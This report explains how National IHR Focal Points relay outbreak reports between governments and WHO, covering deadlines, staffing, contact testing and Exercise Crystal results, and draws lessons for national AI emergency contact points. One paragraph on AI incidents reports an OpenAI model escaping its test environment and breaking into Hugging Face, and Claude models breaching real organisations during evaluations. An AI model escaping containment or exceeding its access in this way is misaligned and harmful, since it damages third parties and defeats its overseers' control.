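# National IHR Focal Points and what they suggest for national AI emergency contact points

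## What National IHR Focal Points are and why they are compared with AI contact points

A National IHR Focal Point is the office through which a country's government and the World Health Organization (WHO) exchange urgent messages about outbreaks and other health emergencies. WHO must be able to reach it at any time. The International Health Regulations (IHR), an agreement on reporting and managing health events that may cross borders, require countries to run one. According to WHO's *International Health Regulations*, the agreement is binding on 196 countries, including all 194 WHO member states. The member states adopted the current Regulations in May 2005, the duty to report under them began in June 2007, and the latest amendments, from 2024, apply to 182 of the 196 countries. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now propose a similar office for AI incidents.

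### From three diseases to any emergency

The 2005 Regulations introduced the focal point. By the 1990s the previous Regulations, from 1969, covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, and WHO could lawfully use only the information that governments gave it. Governments often reported nothing. *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* (Baker and Fidler, 2006) attributes this to fear of the political and economic consequences of announcing an outbreak.

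WHO began revising the 1969 rules in 1995, after outbreaks of pneumonic plague in India and Ebola in what was then Zaire. The revision was still unfinished in 2003, when severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) spread quickly from country to country. The 1969 rules required states to report only listed diseases, and SARS was new, so no state had to report its cases. *Global Public Health Security* (Rodier, Greenspan and colleagues, 2007) credits the outbreak with bringing the subject to the attention of heads of state and confirming that the old rules did not fit most emerging diseases.

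Two changes in the new text made a contact office necessary. States must now report any event that may be a public health emergency of international concern, the formal alert that WHO's Director-General can declare. Officials decide whether an event qualifies by asking four questions from Annex 2 of the Regulations: whether the harm to public health is serious, whether the event is unusual, whether it could well spread abroad, and whether it could well lead other countries to restrict travel or trade. If the answer to at least two is yes, the state must report the event. States must always report smallpox, polio, SARS and human influenza of a new subtype.

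The reporting criteria are deliberately broad, and most events that states report will never be declared emergencies. Baker and Fidler describe a trial in which British investigators applied a draft of the four questions to the 30 events that the surveillance bulletin for England and Wales had covered in 2003, and found 12 of them reportable.

The other change is that WHO may now ask a government about newspaper stories, reports from other countries and information from non-governmental organisations. Each state therefore needed somebody to report to WHO and somebody to answer WHO's questions, and the Regulations give both jobs to the same office.

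### The office and its two duties

Article 1 defines the focal point as a "national centre, designated by each State Party, which shall be accessible at all times" to WHO. A State Party is a state bound by the Regulations. WHO's July 2006 guide, *Designation/establishment of National IHR Focal Points*, explains that WHO expected each focal point to be an office rather than an individual, since no single person can answer the telephone all year. The focal point's counterpart at WHO is the WHO IHR Contact Point (below, the WHO contact point), which must be just as reachable. Each of WHO's six regional offices has one.

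WHO and the focal points also share a password-protected website, the Event Information Site. According to WHO's *National IHR Focal Points*, WHO uses the site to post information and alerts about acute risks that may cross borders, and focal points use it to find each other's contact details so they can write to each other directly.

Article 4 gives the focal point two duties. It sends urgent communications to the WHO contact point on the state's behalf. It also passes information to the relevant government departments and combines what they report back, including those responsible for disease surveillance, airports and seaports, public health services, clinics and hospitals. This domestic duty gets less attention, but the first depends on it, because the focal point needs information from places such as hospitals to have anything to send to WHO.

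The urgent communications are those under Articles 6 to 12.

| Article | What passes between the state and WHO |
|---|---|
| 6, notification | The state reports an event that may be a public health emergency of international concern, along with the measures it has taken, and keeps sending details. |
| 7, information-sharing | The state gives WHO all relevant information about an unexpected or unusual event that may be such an emergency, whatever its origin. |
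| 8, consultation | The state keeps WHO advised of an event that does not require notification, often because too little is known, and asks for advice. |
| 9, other reports | WHO tells the state what it has heard from other sources. The state tells WHO of evidence of a risk abroad that could spread through people, disease-carrying animals or goods. |
| 10, verification | WHO asks whether a report from another source is true, and the state answers. |
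| 11, information from WHO | WHO sends states, in confidence, what they need to respond to a risk, and consults the affected state before releasing information about it. |
| 12, determination | The Director-General consults the affected state on whether the event is a public health emergency of international concern. |

Notification and verification matter most for judging how the office performs. A notification is a report that a state sends before anyone asks for it. In the Regulations, verification means the government's reply confirming the status of an event on its territory, not an inspection. WHO can offer to help assess the event on site, but the state can decline.

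If a state declines, WHO should share what it knows with other states when the size of the risk justifies it. A state that reports first gets some confidentiality. Under Article 11, as set out in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), WHO may not make notifications and consultations generally available to other states until certain conditions hold, such as a declared emergency or confirmed international spread. The list of protected communications does not include answers to verification requests, so on the wording alone, a government that waits for WHO to ask cannot count on the same confidentiality.

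### One message out, one question back

The British government describes its procedure in *International Health Regulations 2005* (2025). For example, a laboratory might find an influenza subtype new to humans in a patient at a Scottish hospital. The hospital would tell local public health staff, who must report at once to the level above them under Annex 1 of the Regulations. Scotland's lead public health agency would telephone the focal point, a team inside the UK Health Security Agency, and then email a written account.

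Influenza of a new subtype always requires notification, so nobody needs to debate the four questions. The focal point asks the health ministry in London to sign off the message and sends it to WHO within 24 hours of the laboratory's confirmation. No other British body should write to WHO on the matter. If the doctors strongly suspect the new subtype, the focal point may talk to WHO before the laboratory result arrives.

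A chemical poisoning in the same hospital would take longer to assess. The focal point would judge the likely international impact with the agency's specialists and the Scottish authorities. If they found the event notifiable, they would draft a formal notice explaining their reasoning, which would also need the ministry's approval. In either case, the state must continue to send information after the first message, including laboratory results, case and death counts, and the measures it has taken. It must also report any difficulties and any support it needs.

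Communication from WHO to focal points often begins with signals that WHO staff find themselves. According to slides from the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO, 2023), WHO's regional office for the Americas, staff detected an average of about 1,000 relevant signals a month and highlighted 40 of them. This work led them to record 35 new events and make 10 postings for focal points on the Event Information Site in an average month.

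One of the signals might be a newspaper story about a cluster of severe pneumonia in Wales. Before acting on the story, WHO must consult the British government and try to verify it. The request usually goes through the regional contact point and WHO's country office, according to another set of slides from PAHO (2023). The focal point replies within a day, if only to acknowledge the request. It also asks the agency's specialists and the Welsh authorities whether the story is true and what it could mean for other countries. If they confirm a potential international emergency, WHO receives a formal notification with the reasons. If the story is false or the event is too small, the focal point tells WHO, the ministry and the Welsh authorities.

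### The three deadlines

Three time limits apply to these exchanges:

- National authorities have 48 hours to assess a report of an urgent event (Annex 1).
- Once they have assessed an event as notifiable, the state has 24 hours to notify WHO through the focal point (Article 6).
- When WHO asks for verification, the state has 24 hours to respond (Article 10).

The first two limits run consecutively, so national authorities have 48 hours to assess a report and then 24 hours to notify WHO, or 72 hours in all. The count begins only when the report reaches the national level. For the levels below, Annex 1 gives no figure in hours, only the word "immediately". A state can therefore meet both deadlines even if an unusual illness goes unrecognised in a district hospital for weeks. Baker and Fidler wrote in 2006 that delays at local and intermediate levels would probably affect timeliness more than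 the last step from the capital to WHO.

A state can meet the 24-hour limit for verification without yet having an answer. Within that time it must send WHO a reply or acknowledgement, along with whatever public health information is available about the event. A focal point that has learned nothing by then can comply by saying that it is looking into the matter. The British procedure mentions only the reply or acknowledgement at this stage.

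### A carrier of messages

The focal point does not have to be the body that detects an outbreak or judges how serious it is. The duty to assess events falls on the State Party as a whole, and WHO lets each government decide whether to assign that task to the focal point. In its 2006 guide, WHO listed coordinating assessments as an optional function in an appendix and noted that focal points are responsible for notification but not necessarily for the assessment behind it. In the United Kingdom, the Health Security Agency leads on both.

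This division of labour makes the record harder to interpret. A late notification may be due to a doctor who did not recognise the disease, a laboratory without the right test, or an official who delayed the draft. The same guide told governments that their focal points would need a procedure for obtaining official clearance, meaning other officials' approval to send a message, within the time limits. A well-run office with staff on duty may still be unable to send a notification because it lacks this clearance.

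### Why AI incidents raise the same question

An AI incident, like an outbreak, can start in one country and do its harm in another. The developer, the data centre and the victims may fall under three different governments, and the officials who first see the damage may not know whom to call. In 2026 an OpenAI model under test escaped its isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had breached real organisations during security evaluations; Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) recounts both cases. OpenAI is an American company, yet Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the Hugging Face breach reportable under European law. Jon Truby, in the TIME article *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, wants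 every country to name an AI emergency contact point that answers around the clock. It is less clear what such an office would do after receiving a report. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, report that no operational criteria exist for deciding when an AI incident should pass from national handling to international coordination. Annex 2 provides roughly such criteria for disease. IHR focal points also have WHO to contact, whereas the essay *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* points out that no international body is responsible for coordinating responses to AI incidents.

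## How states designated their focal points and where they placed them

WHO began asking governments to name focal points four years before its member states adopted the Regulations that make them compulsory. On 21 May 2001 the World Health Assembly, the member states' annual meeting, passed a resolution urging each state to designate one. WHO's Director-General wrote to all the member states in January 2002, asking them to do so and outlining the job. Several governments asked for more detail, and WHO drafted an explanation, *National Focal Points for the International Health Regulations* (2003).

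### From request to duty

The 2002 letter described an office with some standing in government. The office would coordinate the analysis of national health risks that might affect other countries, advise senior officials directly on notifications and on WHO's recommendations, and exchange information with bodies ranging from hospitals to the customs service. It would also coordinate the country's technical contribution to the revision of the Regulations.

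In the 2003 draft, WHO already asked for an office rather than a person. Individuals in the office would be reachable by WHO around the clock, but they did not have to do all of its other work themselves. At first, the office would mainly help with the IHR revision by reading WHO's documents, gathering comments from departments such as transport and agriculture, and promoting the revision at home. Its permanent tasks would start once member states had adopted the revised IHR, but governments could try them out earlier.

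The list of permanent tasks changed before it became law. In its July 2006 guide, WHO separated the functions the Regulations require from those governments may add. The table compares the guide with the 2003 draft.

| Task | 2003 draft | 2006 guide |
|---|---|---|
| Being reachable by WHO at all hours | Included | Mandatory |
| Sending urgent messages to WHO | Not listed | Mandatory |
| Passing information to other departments | Included | Mandatory |
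| Combining what other departments report | Included | Mandatory |
| Coordinating the analysis of events and risks | Included | Optional |
| Advising senior officials on notifications and on WHO's recommendations | Included | Optional |
| Making sure that somebody assesses the country's surveillance and response capacity | Included | Optional |
| Working with WHO on programmes to control epidemics | Included | Optional |

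Sending messages, which WHO had not listed in 2003, became the first duty in Article 4, while most of the analysis and advice became optional. The guide's appendix lists twelve optional functions. The table omits some of them, including joint risk assessment with WHO, contact with airports and seaports, coordination with the emergency services, and agreeing public messages with WHO. WHO called the twelve functions essential to making the Regulations work inside a country. It asked any government that left them out of its focal point's terms of reference to consider who else would perform them.

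Article 4 requires each state to designate a focal point and the authorities that carry out health measures such as quarantine. The committee that reviewed the Regulations after the first year of COVID-19 found that governments often blurred the two, leaving it unclear who was responsible for the health measures. It also found that many focal points lacked resources or a suitable position in government. Dolea (2023) summarises the committee's findings in *Current practice in implementing the IHR provisions related to the National IHR*.

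The 2024 amendments address this confusion by requiring states to name a National IHR Authority to coordinate implementation of the Regulations as a whole. Resolve to Save Lives (2025), a public health organisation, notes that states had traditionally left this coordination to the focal point. A state may give both roles to the same body or to two different ones. The amendments do not bind 13 countries, including the United States, Canada, Brazil and Italy, according to a more recent count in *Update from the World Health Organization*, by WHO's Shideed and Barragán Montes. That count includes Palestine, a State Party since December 2025.

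### The designation letter

A government designates its focal point by writing to WHO's Director-General. In the guide, WHO recommended that the health ministry send the letter in coordination with the foreign ministry. The government may copy it to its mission in Geneva, other national ministries, and WHO's regional and country offices. The letter gives:

- the name and address of the institution, and of the office within it that will serve as focal point;
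- the names of the responsible individuals;
- telephone and fax numbers;
- individual email addresses and a generic one.

The generic address belongs to the office, so it continues to work after an official leaves. This is useful because focal point staff change often. WHO preferred an address that showed the office's connection with the Regulations, and it told governments not to use private email addresses. If the government moves the focal point or changes its details, it sends another letter of the same kind.

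The list does not cover staff numbers, hours, rank or legal powers. WHO advised governments to consider what legal and administrative authority their focal points would need, but a government could designate a focal point without doing so.

Article 4 also requires states to keep the contact details up to date and confirm them every year. The guide set a deadline of 1 March, with a reminder from WHO each January from 2008. The deadline is now 31 March. In 2022, Dolea reports, 146 focal points (74%) confirmed or updated their details and about 50 did not. WHO may still have had the right numbers for many of those 50, but it could not be sure without calling them. By 2023, WHO had replaced an old and unstable contact database with a web platform where focal points can change their own entries at any time.

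### Almost every state has a focal point on paper

Governments designated their focal points quickly, and by 2012 all but one of the 194 States Parties at the time had established one, according to Hardiman (2012), in *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*. Hardiman, who worked in the WHO department that coordinates the Regulations, took this as an early sign of commitment, but also reported that some of the offices did not function as expected and that some of the contact details failed when WHO needed them urgently.

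South Sudan shows that a state can designate a focal point without equipping it adequately. The country committed itself to the Regulations in April 2013, less than two years after independence, and designated the office of the health ministry's director general for international health and coordination. In *Integrated disease surveillance and response in humanitarian context*, Rumunu, Wamala and colleagues (2022) reviewed the country's surveillance system using data from 2019 and 2020. They found that the focal point had too few staff and inadequate means of communication. It had no official email address or telephone line for dealing with WHO and other departments, although a designation letter is supposed to contain such details.

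The office was also separate from the ministry's emergency preparedness and response department, which ran national disease surveillance. South Sudan had no permanent body to coordinate the health ministry with other departments, and they cooperated only during outbreaks.

South Sudan nonetheless notified WHO in 2019 of a yellow fever outbreak and of measles outbreaks in 20 counties. Rumunu and colleagues do not explain how the country sent these notifications, but WHO's country office in Juba, where some of them worked, may have helped. The case suggests that a country can notify WHO without a properly equipped focal point if WHO already has a strong presence there. It is weaker evidence about speed, since the paper gives no times for the notifications. The paper's account of the focal point's shortcomings is fairly credible because its co-authors include officials of the health ministry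 that houses the focal point.

WHO's instructions to governments have changed little in the meantime. In May 2026, WHO still directed focal points to its guide on setting them up. It described a revision as "anticipated", based on a global study of focal points' experiences and needs. WHO's publication record lists only the July 2006 edition of the guide, which predates both COVID-19 and the National IHR Authority.

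### What focal points reported about themselves in 2019

Most of the figures on how focal points are set up come from one WHO-commissioned survey. Packer, Halabi and colleagues (2021), in *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences*, invited the focal points of all 196 States Parties to take part in October and November 2019. They drew on themes from 25 earlier interviews to write a questionnaire of 56 questions, most of them answered with yes or no or on a scale. WHO officials commented on a draft, and WHO had the questionnaire translated into its six official languages.

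Each focal point could return one questionnaire, completed by a staff member it chose or by several people together. The researchers received replies from 121 focal points, a response rate of 62%. Of these, 105 answered every question and 16 answered some. Eight states sent two questionnaires, and the researchers counted only the first.

The answers are the offices' assessments of themselves. Packer and colleagues did not compare them with records of messages sent or calls answered, and they warn that respondents may have given the answers they thought were expected, even though the survey was anonymous. They also warn that the 75 focal points that did not reply may differ from those that did. An office without staff or a working email account is less likely to fill in an online questionnaire. In another WHO survey, on countries' health capacities, Hardiman observed that some of the countries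 that did not respond were among those with the greatest difficulties.

Both problems probably make the focal points look better than they were, so the survey's unfavourable percentages are more likely to be too low than too high. Nearly half of the replies came from Europe and Africa, so the results describe those regions better than others. The survey also closed just before COVID-19, so it doesn't cover any changes governments made because of the pandemic.

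With those limits in mind, the answers suggest that staff knew their core duties. About 93% considered themselves mostly or entirely familiar with the mandatory functions, but only 66% said the same of the optional ones, which WHO had thought essential. The guide was "very useful" to 62% of respondents and less useful to 30%, while the rest had never heard of it.

### Where governments put the office

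The Regulations do not tell a government where to place its focal point. In the survey, 79% of responding states placed it in the health ministry. The rest placed it in a closely related ministry, such as social affairs, or in a national institute for health or disease control.

Placing the focal point in a health ministry has the advantage of putting it alongside staff who work on disease every day and the minister who has to answer for an outbreak. But a health ministry has less influence over the rest of the government. Only 55% of respondents thought that most or all of their colleagues in other relevant ministries and agencies knew how and when to involve the focal point. Nearly 10% said they had no access to the ministries and decision-makers they needed. Hardiman had already noted in 2012 that focal points saw the value of working with other departments but lacked the power to bring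 them together. This lack of influence matters most for chemical and radiological events, which an environment ministry or a nuclear regulator may learn of first.

Packer and colleagues report these results for all placements together, so their survey cannot show whether focal points elsewhere in government do better. A focal point needs specialists who can judge an event, someone to answer calls at night, and access to a minister. The United Kingdom, Germany, the United States and Australia have each met these needs differently.

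The United Kingdom's focal point is a team in the division of the UK Health Security Agency that handles tuberculosis, acute respiratory infections, diseases caught from animals, emerging infections and travel health, so many of the experts it would consult about a new virus are close colleagues. The agency's Chief Medical Advisor oversees the work, and the team can be reached by telephone and email at any hour. The arrangement's weakness is its distance from ministers. Under the protocol in *International Health Regulations 2005*, the focal point needs the health ministry's approval even for informal messages to WHO about events that do not meet the criteria. The agency also houses the country's new National IHR Authority, so the same institution coordinates implementation and sends the messages.

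Germany, by contrast, chose an office outside the health sector. In an act of July 2007, parliament designated the interior ministry's situation centre and told it to work with the national authorities responsible for the subject at hand (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2007). According to the German Medical Association (Bundesärztekammer, 2024), the role has belonged since 2010 to the Joint Information and Situation Centre (GMLZ). The federal civil protection office runs the centre, again under the interior ministry. When an event involves a communicable disease, the Robert Koch Institute, the national public health institute, coordinates the work on the report and any further measures.

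A civil protection centre is used to receiving all kinds of alarms, which suits the IHR because they cover chemical and radiological events as well as infections. But most of a focal point's work concerns infections, as WHO had predicted in its guide, and the German centre depends on an institute under a different ministry to handle them. The Bundesärztekammer wanted that institute to become Germany's National IHR Authority because the country's knowledge of infectious disease is concentrated there. It proposed that the institute and the centre continue to work together, and did not ask the government to move the focal point.

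A situation centre does not necessarily have staff at their desks all night. A flyer from the civil protection office, BBK's *Gemeinsames Melde- und Lagezentrum* (2005), gave the centre's hours as 7.30 to 18.30 on weekdays, with an official on call by telephone at other times and extra cover during emergencies. The flyer appeared five years before the centre became the focal point, and the hours may well have changed. On-call cover can also satisfy the Regulations, as long as someone answers.

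The United States divided the job among three parts of its health department. HHS's *International Health Regulations (IHR)*, which the department last reviewed in November 2024, describes a structure dating from July 2007:

- The Secretary's Operations Center watches for messages day and night and helps to send replies.
- A programme office in the department's Office of Global Affairs coordinates assessments and notifications across the federal government.
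- The Assistant Secretary for Preparedness and Response authorises formal messages to WHO.

This arrangement uses a centre that is already staffed at night and gives a senior official a defined place inside the focal point. ASPR's *HHS Secretary's Operations Center (SOC)* explains that the operations centre is also the department's main emergency centre and briefs its leaders. It therefore already has a way to reach them. However, an urgent message may have to pass through three units before it leaves the building. The operations centre also has many other duties, including allocating resources in a crisis and keeping the government running. The programme office provides the focal point with its own staff, who work on the Regulations in quieter periods.

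Australia also attached its focal point to an emergency centre, the National Incident Centre, but kept it within the health minister's department. The centre supports national coordination of health emergencies, according to *Description of events reported to the Australian National Focal Point, 2014–2023* (Talwar and Kirk, 2026), so the focal point sits beside the people who would coordinate a national response. However, many decisions about an outbreak are made outside the department, because the Australian constitution gives authority over health responses to the states and territories.

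Each of these placements still requires arrangements with others. The British focal point needs the ministry's approval, the German one outside specialists, the American one cooperation among its three parts, and the Australian one information from the states. Accordingly, the committee that reviewed the Regulations after the West African Ebola epidemic did not recommend a particular ministry. As WHO summarises its advice, a focal point should have enough experienced and senior staff, access to senior officials in health and other sectors, and established links with sources of information at every level of government.

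### One office for several governments

The Regulations provide for one national centre per State Party, regardless of how the state divides power internally. In a federation, the centre speaks for regional governments that it does not control. If a state has overseas territories, its centre may be responsible for places many time zones away.

The UK government and the devolved administrations jointly designated the Health Security Agency as the focal point for England, Scotland, Wales, Northern Ireland, the Overseas Territories and the Crown Dependencies, such as Jersey. Each territory's lead public health agency must discuss with the focal point any incident that might affect health, trade or traffic abroad, and any relevant incident it hears of outside its own borders. It can also ask the focal point for advice at any time. Under *International Health Regulations 2005*, the territories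 can ask that officials always assess a disease of particular concern to them against the four questions in Annex 2, even if it matters little in Britain.

Australia's focal point has less influence over the information it receives. For most domestic events involving a disease on the national list, its main role is to notify the states and territories, which decide on the response under their own laws. They also decide what to report to the focal point and when. Until a state or territory reports an event, the national office may not know about it, and the 48 hours for national assessment do not begin. Talwar and Kirk see the new National IHR Authority as an opportunity to bring outbreak data together nationally despite this division of powers.

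Some countries may have designated more than one office. One respondent to the survey by Packer and colleagues, explaining why their focal point had once decided not to notify WHO of a possible emergency, said that as "the secondary designated FP, it is not my responsibility". It is unclear from the answer whether the primary office notified WHO instead. Dolea mentions special arrangements for territories and countries that are not members of WHO, through the WHO contact points in the regional offices.

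## Staffing and round-the-clock reachability

The Regulations require every focal point, wherever a government places it, to be accessible to WHO at all times. Each government decides how to meet this requirement. It can staff a desk day and night, or it can have one employee on call by phone outside office hours.

### What the office needs

PAHO's *Standard Operating Procedures* (2017), a template that governments fill in with their own posts and numbers, describes the second arrangement. A duty officer from the ministry's staff serves a 14-day turn, starting at 8 a.m. on a Monday, and is responsible for WHO's messages around the clock. The roster names a back-up for each turn. Officers who cannot finish their turn must tell the focal point's coordinator at once so that someone else can take over. The coordinator can shorten turns during an emergency and lengthen them around holidays.

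The duty officer needs a shared mailbox and an office-owned mobile phone used only for IHR business. Several people can open the mailbox, and the duty officer checks it in and out of office hours. If nobody answers the phone, WHO calls the coordinator's mobile, and then that of the senior official responsible for the focal point, such as the chief medical officer. The coordinator also tracks how long the office takes to reply.

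Duty officers change over between eight and nine on Mondays, when the outgoing officer briefs the incoming one on anything that still needs attention. PAHO's template doesn't require a written handover note, but one would be useful because an officer woken at night can't easily check what was said the week before. The template does recommend a register of every event the focal point assesses, so a new duty officer can at least look up earlier decisions. Each entry gives the dates, the Annex 2 criteria the event met, the decision and the reasons for it.

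Telephone numbers and passwords stop working without anyone noticing, so the office has to test them. PAHO suggests that the coordinator test them every one to three months. PAHO also runs its own tests, in which the duty officer should answer an email within two hours and give their name.

### A staffed desk compared with an on-call roster

Staffing one desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which would require 4.2 people on 40-hour contracts even if none of them ever took a day off. A more realistic estimate starts from 260 weekdays a year and subtracts 25 days of annual leave, 10 public holidays, 7 days of sickness and 8 days of training. That leaves 210 eight-hour days, or 1,680 hours per person, so covering all 8,760 hours in a year takes about 5.2 people.

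One desk therefore takes about five full-time staff. Overlapping the three daily shifts by half an hour for handovers raises that to 5.5. This still leaves only one person in the room, with no manager and nobody to take a second call. Putting two people on every shift would take more than ten staff.

An on-call roster needs no extra posts because it uses existing ministry staff. PAHO's example office hours total 39.5 a week, so the on-call officer covers the other 128.5 hours, or 76% of the week. If six people share the roster in two-week turns, each is on duty for nearly nine weeks a year and on back-up for about as long again. In a small ministry with only three suitable officers, each would be on duty or back-up for two-thirds of the year.

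The low volume of messages favours the roster. *Public health event communication under the International Health Regulations (2005)* (Li and Li, 2019) reports that the WHO contact point for the Western Pacific received 5,809 emails from member states in the region between September 2006 and January 2017. That is fewer than two a month from each of the 27 States Parties there, even with messages from exercises included. PAHO's *International Health Regulations (2005) National Focal Points Regional Meeting* (2018) mentions an average of two events a week that require some action across the Americas, or about three a year for each of the region's 35 states. Five people hired only to wait for WHO's messages would have very little to do at night. These are averages, though, and one duty officer may not be enough during an epidemic.

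A staffed desk makes more sense where the government already runs one for other emergencies, as the United States does in its health department's operations centre. The focal point adds only a few messages to the work of staff who are already on duty. For most other countries an on-call officer is the affordable choice, but that officer may be asleep, on a flight or out of range. The back-up and the second and third telephone numbers are for those cases.

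### Turnover and contact details from 2017 to 2023

In 2017 WHO had round-the-clock contact details for 98% of focal points, all but about four of the 196. WHO also put turnover among the staff primarily responsible for the focal points at about 20% a year, which means about 39 new people to reach every year, or about three a month.

At that rate, if changes fell evenly over the year and governments corrected their entries only at the annual confirmation, one name in ten would be out of date on an average day, and one in five just before the next confirmation. If nobody corrected the list for three years, almost half of the names would be wrong (1 − 0.8³ = 0.49). A shared mailbox and an office telephone prevent most of the damage, but a list of personal mobile numbers does not. Under PAHO's template, the coordinator also needs a senior official's approval before sending WHO a new number,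 which can only slow the correction.

Packer and colleagues surveyed focal points in late 2019. More than 10% of respondents said that their country had no system to make the focal point accessible at all times. These countries, about a dozen in all, therefore did not meet the one condition in the Regulations' definition of a focal point. About 17% of respondents said that they lacked adequate information technology for their communications. Most respondents (79%) were strongly confident that they could send urgent messages to WHO, and 17% were somewhat confident.

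Half of the respondents said that neither the focal point nor the government supported staff development. This lack of support matters more where staff change often, which is why some respondents asked for more frequent training. About 31% said a staff shortage could affect how quickly they notified WHO.

The survey suggests lower turnover than WHO's 20%. Nearly 10% of respondents had been in the office for less than a year, while 59% had been there for five years or more. Both sets of figures can be right, because WHO counted changes in the person primarily responsible, and the new person may already have worked in the same office. Any member of staff could fill in the survey questionnaire, and an experienced one was the natural choice.

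WHO expects governments to train their own new focal point staff. Its *IHR Coordination, National IHR Focal Point Functions and Advocacy* lists a training package for the unit's staff among the steps for countries. WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) also mentions direct support for training and onboarding focal point staff in Mauritius and South Sudan.

The same report shows that 99 focal points, or 50%, updated their contact information in 2023. Dolea gives a figure of 146, or 74%, for 2022, but it includes focal points that only confirmed that their old details were still correct. For 2023 WHO mentions only updates, so part of the drop may come from a change in what it counted. If the 2023 figure also includes confirmations, only 64 of the 161 focal points outside the Americas, or 40%, would have updated or confirmed their details, because all 35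 states in the Americas did so that year.

### A listed contact and a reachable one

WHO may have a telephone number on file for an office that never answers it. The Americas offer the best comparison between listed contacts and working ones, because PAHO both collects countries' annual confirmations of their contact details and tests the lines. It began the tests in 2007, has run them twice a year since 2012, and sends each country its own results so that the country can fix any failures. The figures below come from PAHO (2020), PAHO (2021), PAHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations* (2024) and PAHO (2025).

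| Test | States that had confirmed or updated their details that year (of 35) | States that PAHO reached (of 35) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 35 | 33 by telephone, 32 by email |
| 2021 | 25 | 23 by both |
| 2023 | 35 | 29 by both |
| June 2024 | 35 | 33 by both |
| December 2024 | 35 | 32 by both |

In 2023 every government in the region told WHO that its details were correct, but PAHO still failed to reach six of them by both channels, so the complete list overstated how many offices would respond. Confirmations can also understate reachability, since an office that ignores the annual form may still answer its telephone. Only 25 states confirmed their details in 2021, when WHO had just moved the procedure to a new online platform. Eight of the others updated their list of Event Information Site users without confirming the focal point's details. PAHO's test result for that year is also generous,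 because PAHO counted an office as reached if both channels worked on at least one occasion.

PAHO also published how quickly the offices answered its December 2024 email. Of the 35 offices, 24 replied within an hour, 32 within 24 hours, and 34 within 36 hours. Every state was reachable by at least one of the two channels, though three would have missed a 24-hour deadline for acknowledging a message if email had been the only channel. These are good results, but the offices only had to reply with a name.

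### How Exercise Crystal works

The longest published series of tests comes from the Western Pacific, a region that stretches from China and Mongolia to the smallest Pacific islands. WHO's regional office in Manila has run a simulation called IHR Exercise Crystal every year since 2008 except 2009, when the focal points were sending real messages about the influenza pandemic. Goddard, Khut and Samaan, who all work for that office, analysed the 16 exercises up to 2024 in *Exercise Crystal* (2025).

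Until 2015 the organisers invited the region's 27 States Parties, except in 2014, when they ran a joint exercise with an international network of food safety authorities and invited only the 11 countries that belonged to it. Since 2016 they have invited all 37 countries and areas that the regional office works with, including territories that are not States Parties. Twenty-two of the 37 are Pacific islands. On average, 78% of those invited took part.

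Each exercise presents the focal points with an invented emergency. Eleven of the 16 scenarios were outbreaks of a respiratory virus. WHO's *Exercise Crystal* (2018) describes a less ordinary one, in which a deadly bacterium is released at a music festival and other public events in several countries. WHO staff contact the participants by email and telephone and hold a conference call with them. The participants should then notify WHO of the event, supply information for a posting on the Event Information Site, and consult other parts of their government. For the consultations, they can write to a "Simulator", played by WHO staff, which stands in for other ministries and experts and answers emails but never writes first.

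Goddard and colleagues measured performance with six indicators. Not every exercise tested all of them, so the means cover between 9 and 16 exercises.

| Indicator | What counted as success | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Email | WHO reached the office by email during the exercise | 99% |
| Telephone | WHO reached the office by telephone during the exercise | 64% |
| Conference call | The office joined a telephone or video conference at the start or end | 73% |
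| Notification | The office emailed WHO to notify it of the event | 80% |
| Event Information Site | The office emailed WHO information for a posting | 77% |
| Other sectors | The office contacted the Simulator or a nominated agency | 73% |

### Sixteen exercises, from 2008 to 2024

The next table shows the results for eight of the years, as percentages of participating offices. A dash means no data.

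| Year and scenario | Took part | Email | Telephone | Conference call | Notified WHO | Information for the site | Other sectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008, unknown disease | 23 of 27 | 83% | 57% | – | – | – | – |
| 2011, severe respiratory illness | 18 of 27 | 94% | 50% | 89% | 28% | 50% | – |
| 2016, new coronavirus | 28 of 37 | 100% | 29% | 29% | 79% | 75% | 64% |
| 2017, new influenza in cats and people | 30 of 37 | 100% | 87% | 60% | 87% | 80% | 80% |
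| 2018, deliberate release of a bacterium | 30 of 37 | 100% | 83% | 67% | 87% | 80% | 53% |
| 2022, new influenza | 24 of 37 | 100% | 50% | 96% | 96% | 100% | 88% |
| 2023, radiological event | 33 of 37 | 100% | 61% | 94% | 91% | 42% | 52% |
| 2024, Oropouche virus | 35 of 37 | 100% | 60% | 100% | 57% | 89% | 66% |

Email has worked for every participant since 2012. Telephone results have fluctuated, from 57% in the first exercise to 87% in the best year and 60% in 2024. Attendance at the conference call rose from 29% in 2016 to 100% in 2024. Offices have evidently become good at joining a call they expect, but 16 years of exercises have not clearly improved their ability to answer one they do not expect.

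Because email works so well, the telephone matters little in daily business. In the decade of messages that Li and Li reviewed, telephone calls were rare and an email accompanied every one. But an email sent at night helps only if something wakes the person responsible for reading it. The telephone is the channel for the few messages that cannot wait until morning, so poor telephone reachability makes the office less accessible at night, when the Regulations still require it to be accessible.

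The share of participants that sent a notification rose from 28% in 2011 to 91% in 2023, then fell to 57% in 2024, the lowest figure since 2011. Goddard and colleagues conclude that notification improved over time. In 2024, all 35 participants joined the conference call and 31 sent information for the Event Information Site, but only 20 sent a notification. At least 11 offices therefore shared details of the event without formally notifying WHO. They may have judged that the scenario, an outbreak of the insect-borne virus Oropouche, did not meet the criteria, or they may have overlooked the step. Because the scenario changes every time, one year's result is weak evidence about the trend.

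In the 2023 radiological scenario, 30 of the 33 participants notified WHO, so most offices recognised that the event fell under the Regulations. But only 14 supplied information for the Event Information Site, and only 17 contacted another sector, the lowest share for that indicator in any exercise. The share was almost as low, at 53%, in the 2018 scenario, which involved the deliberate release of a bacterium. Focal points consulted other agencies most in the influenza and food poisoning scenarios, where the health ministry already knows the subject. When the expertise lay elsewhere, such as with a nuclear regulator, about half didn't ask for it.

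The 73% average for contact with other sectors includes a perfect score from 2014, when ten countries took part in an exercise designed to connect focal points with food safety officials. Without that year, the average is 70%. But the organisers could see only emails, so an officer who telephoned a colleague in another ministry got no credit, which lowers the average.

### Participants and invited states

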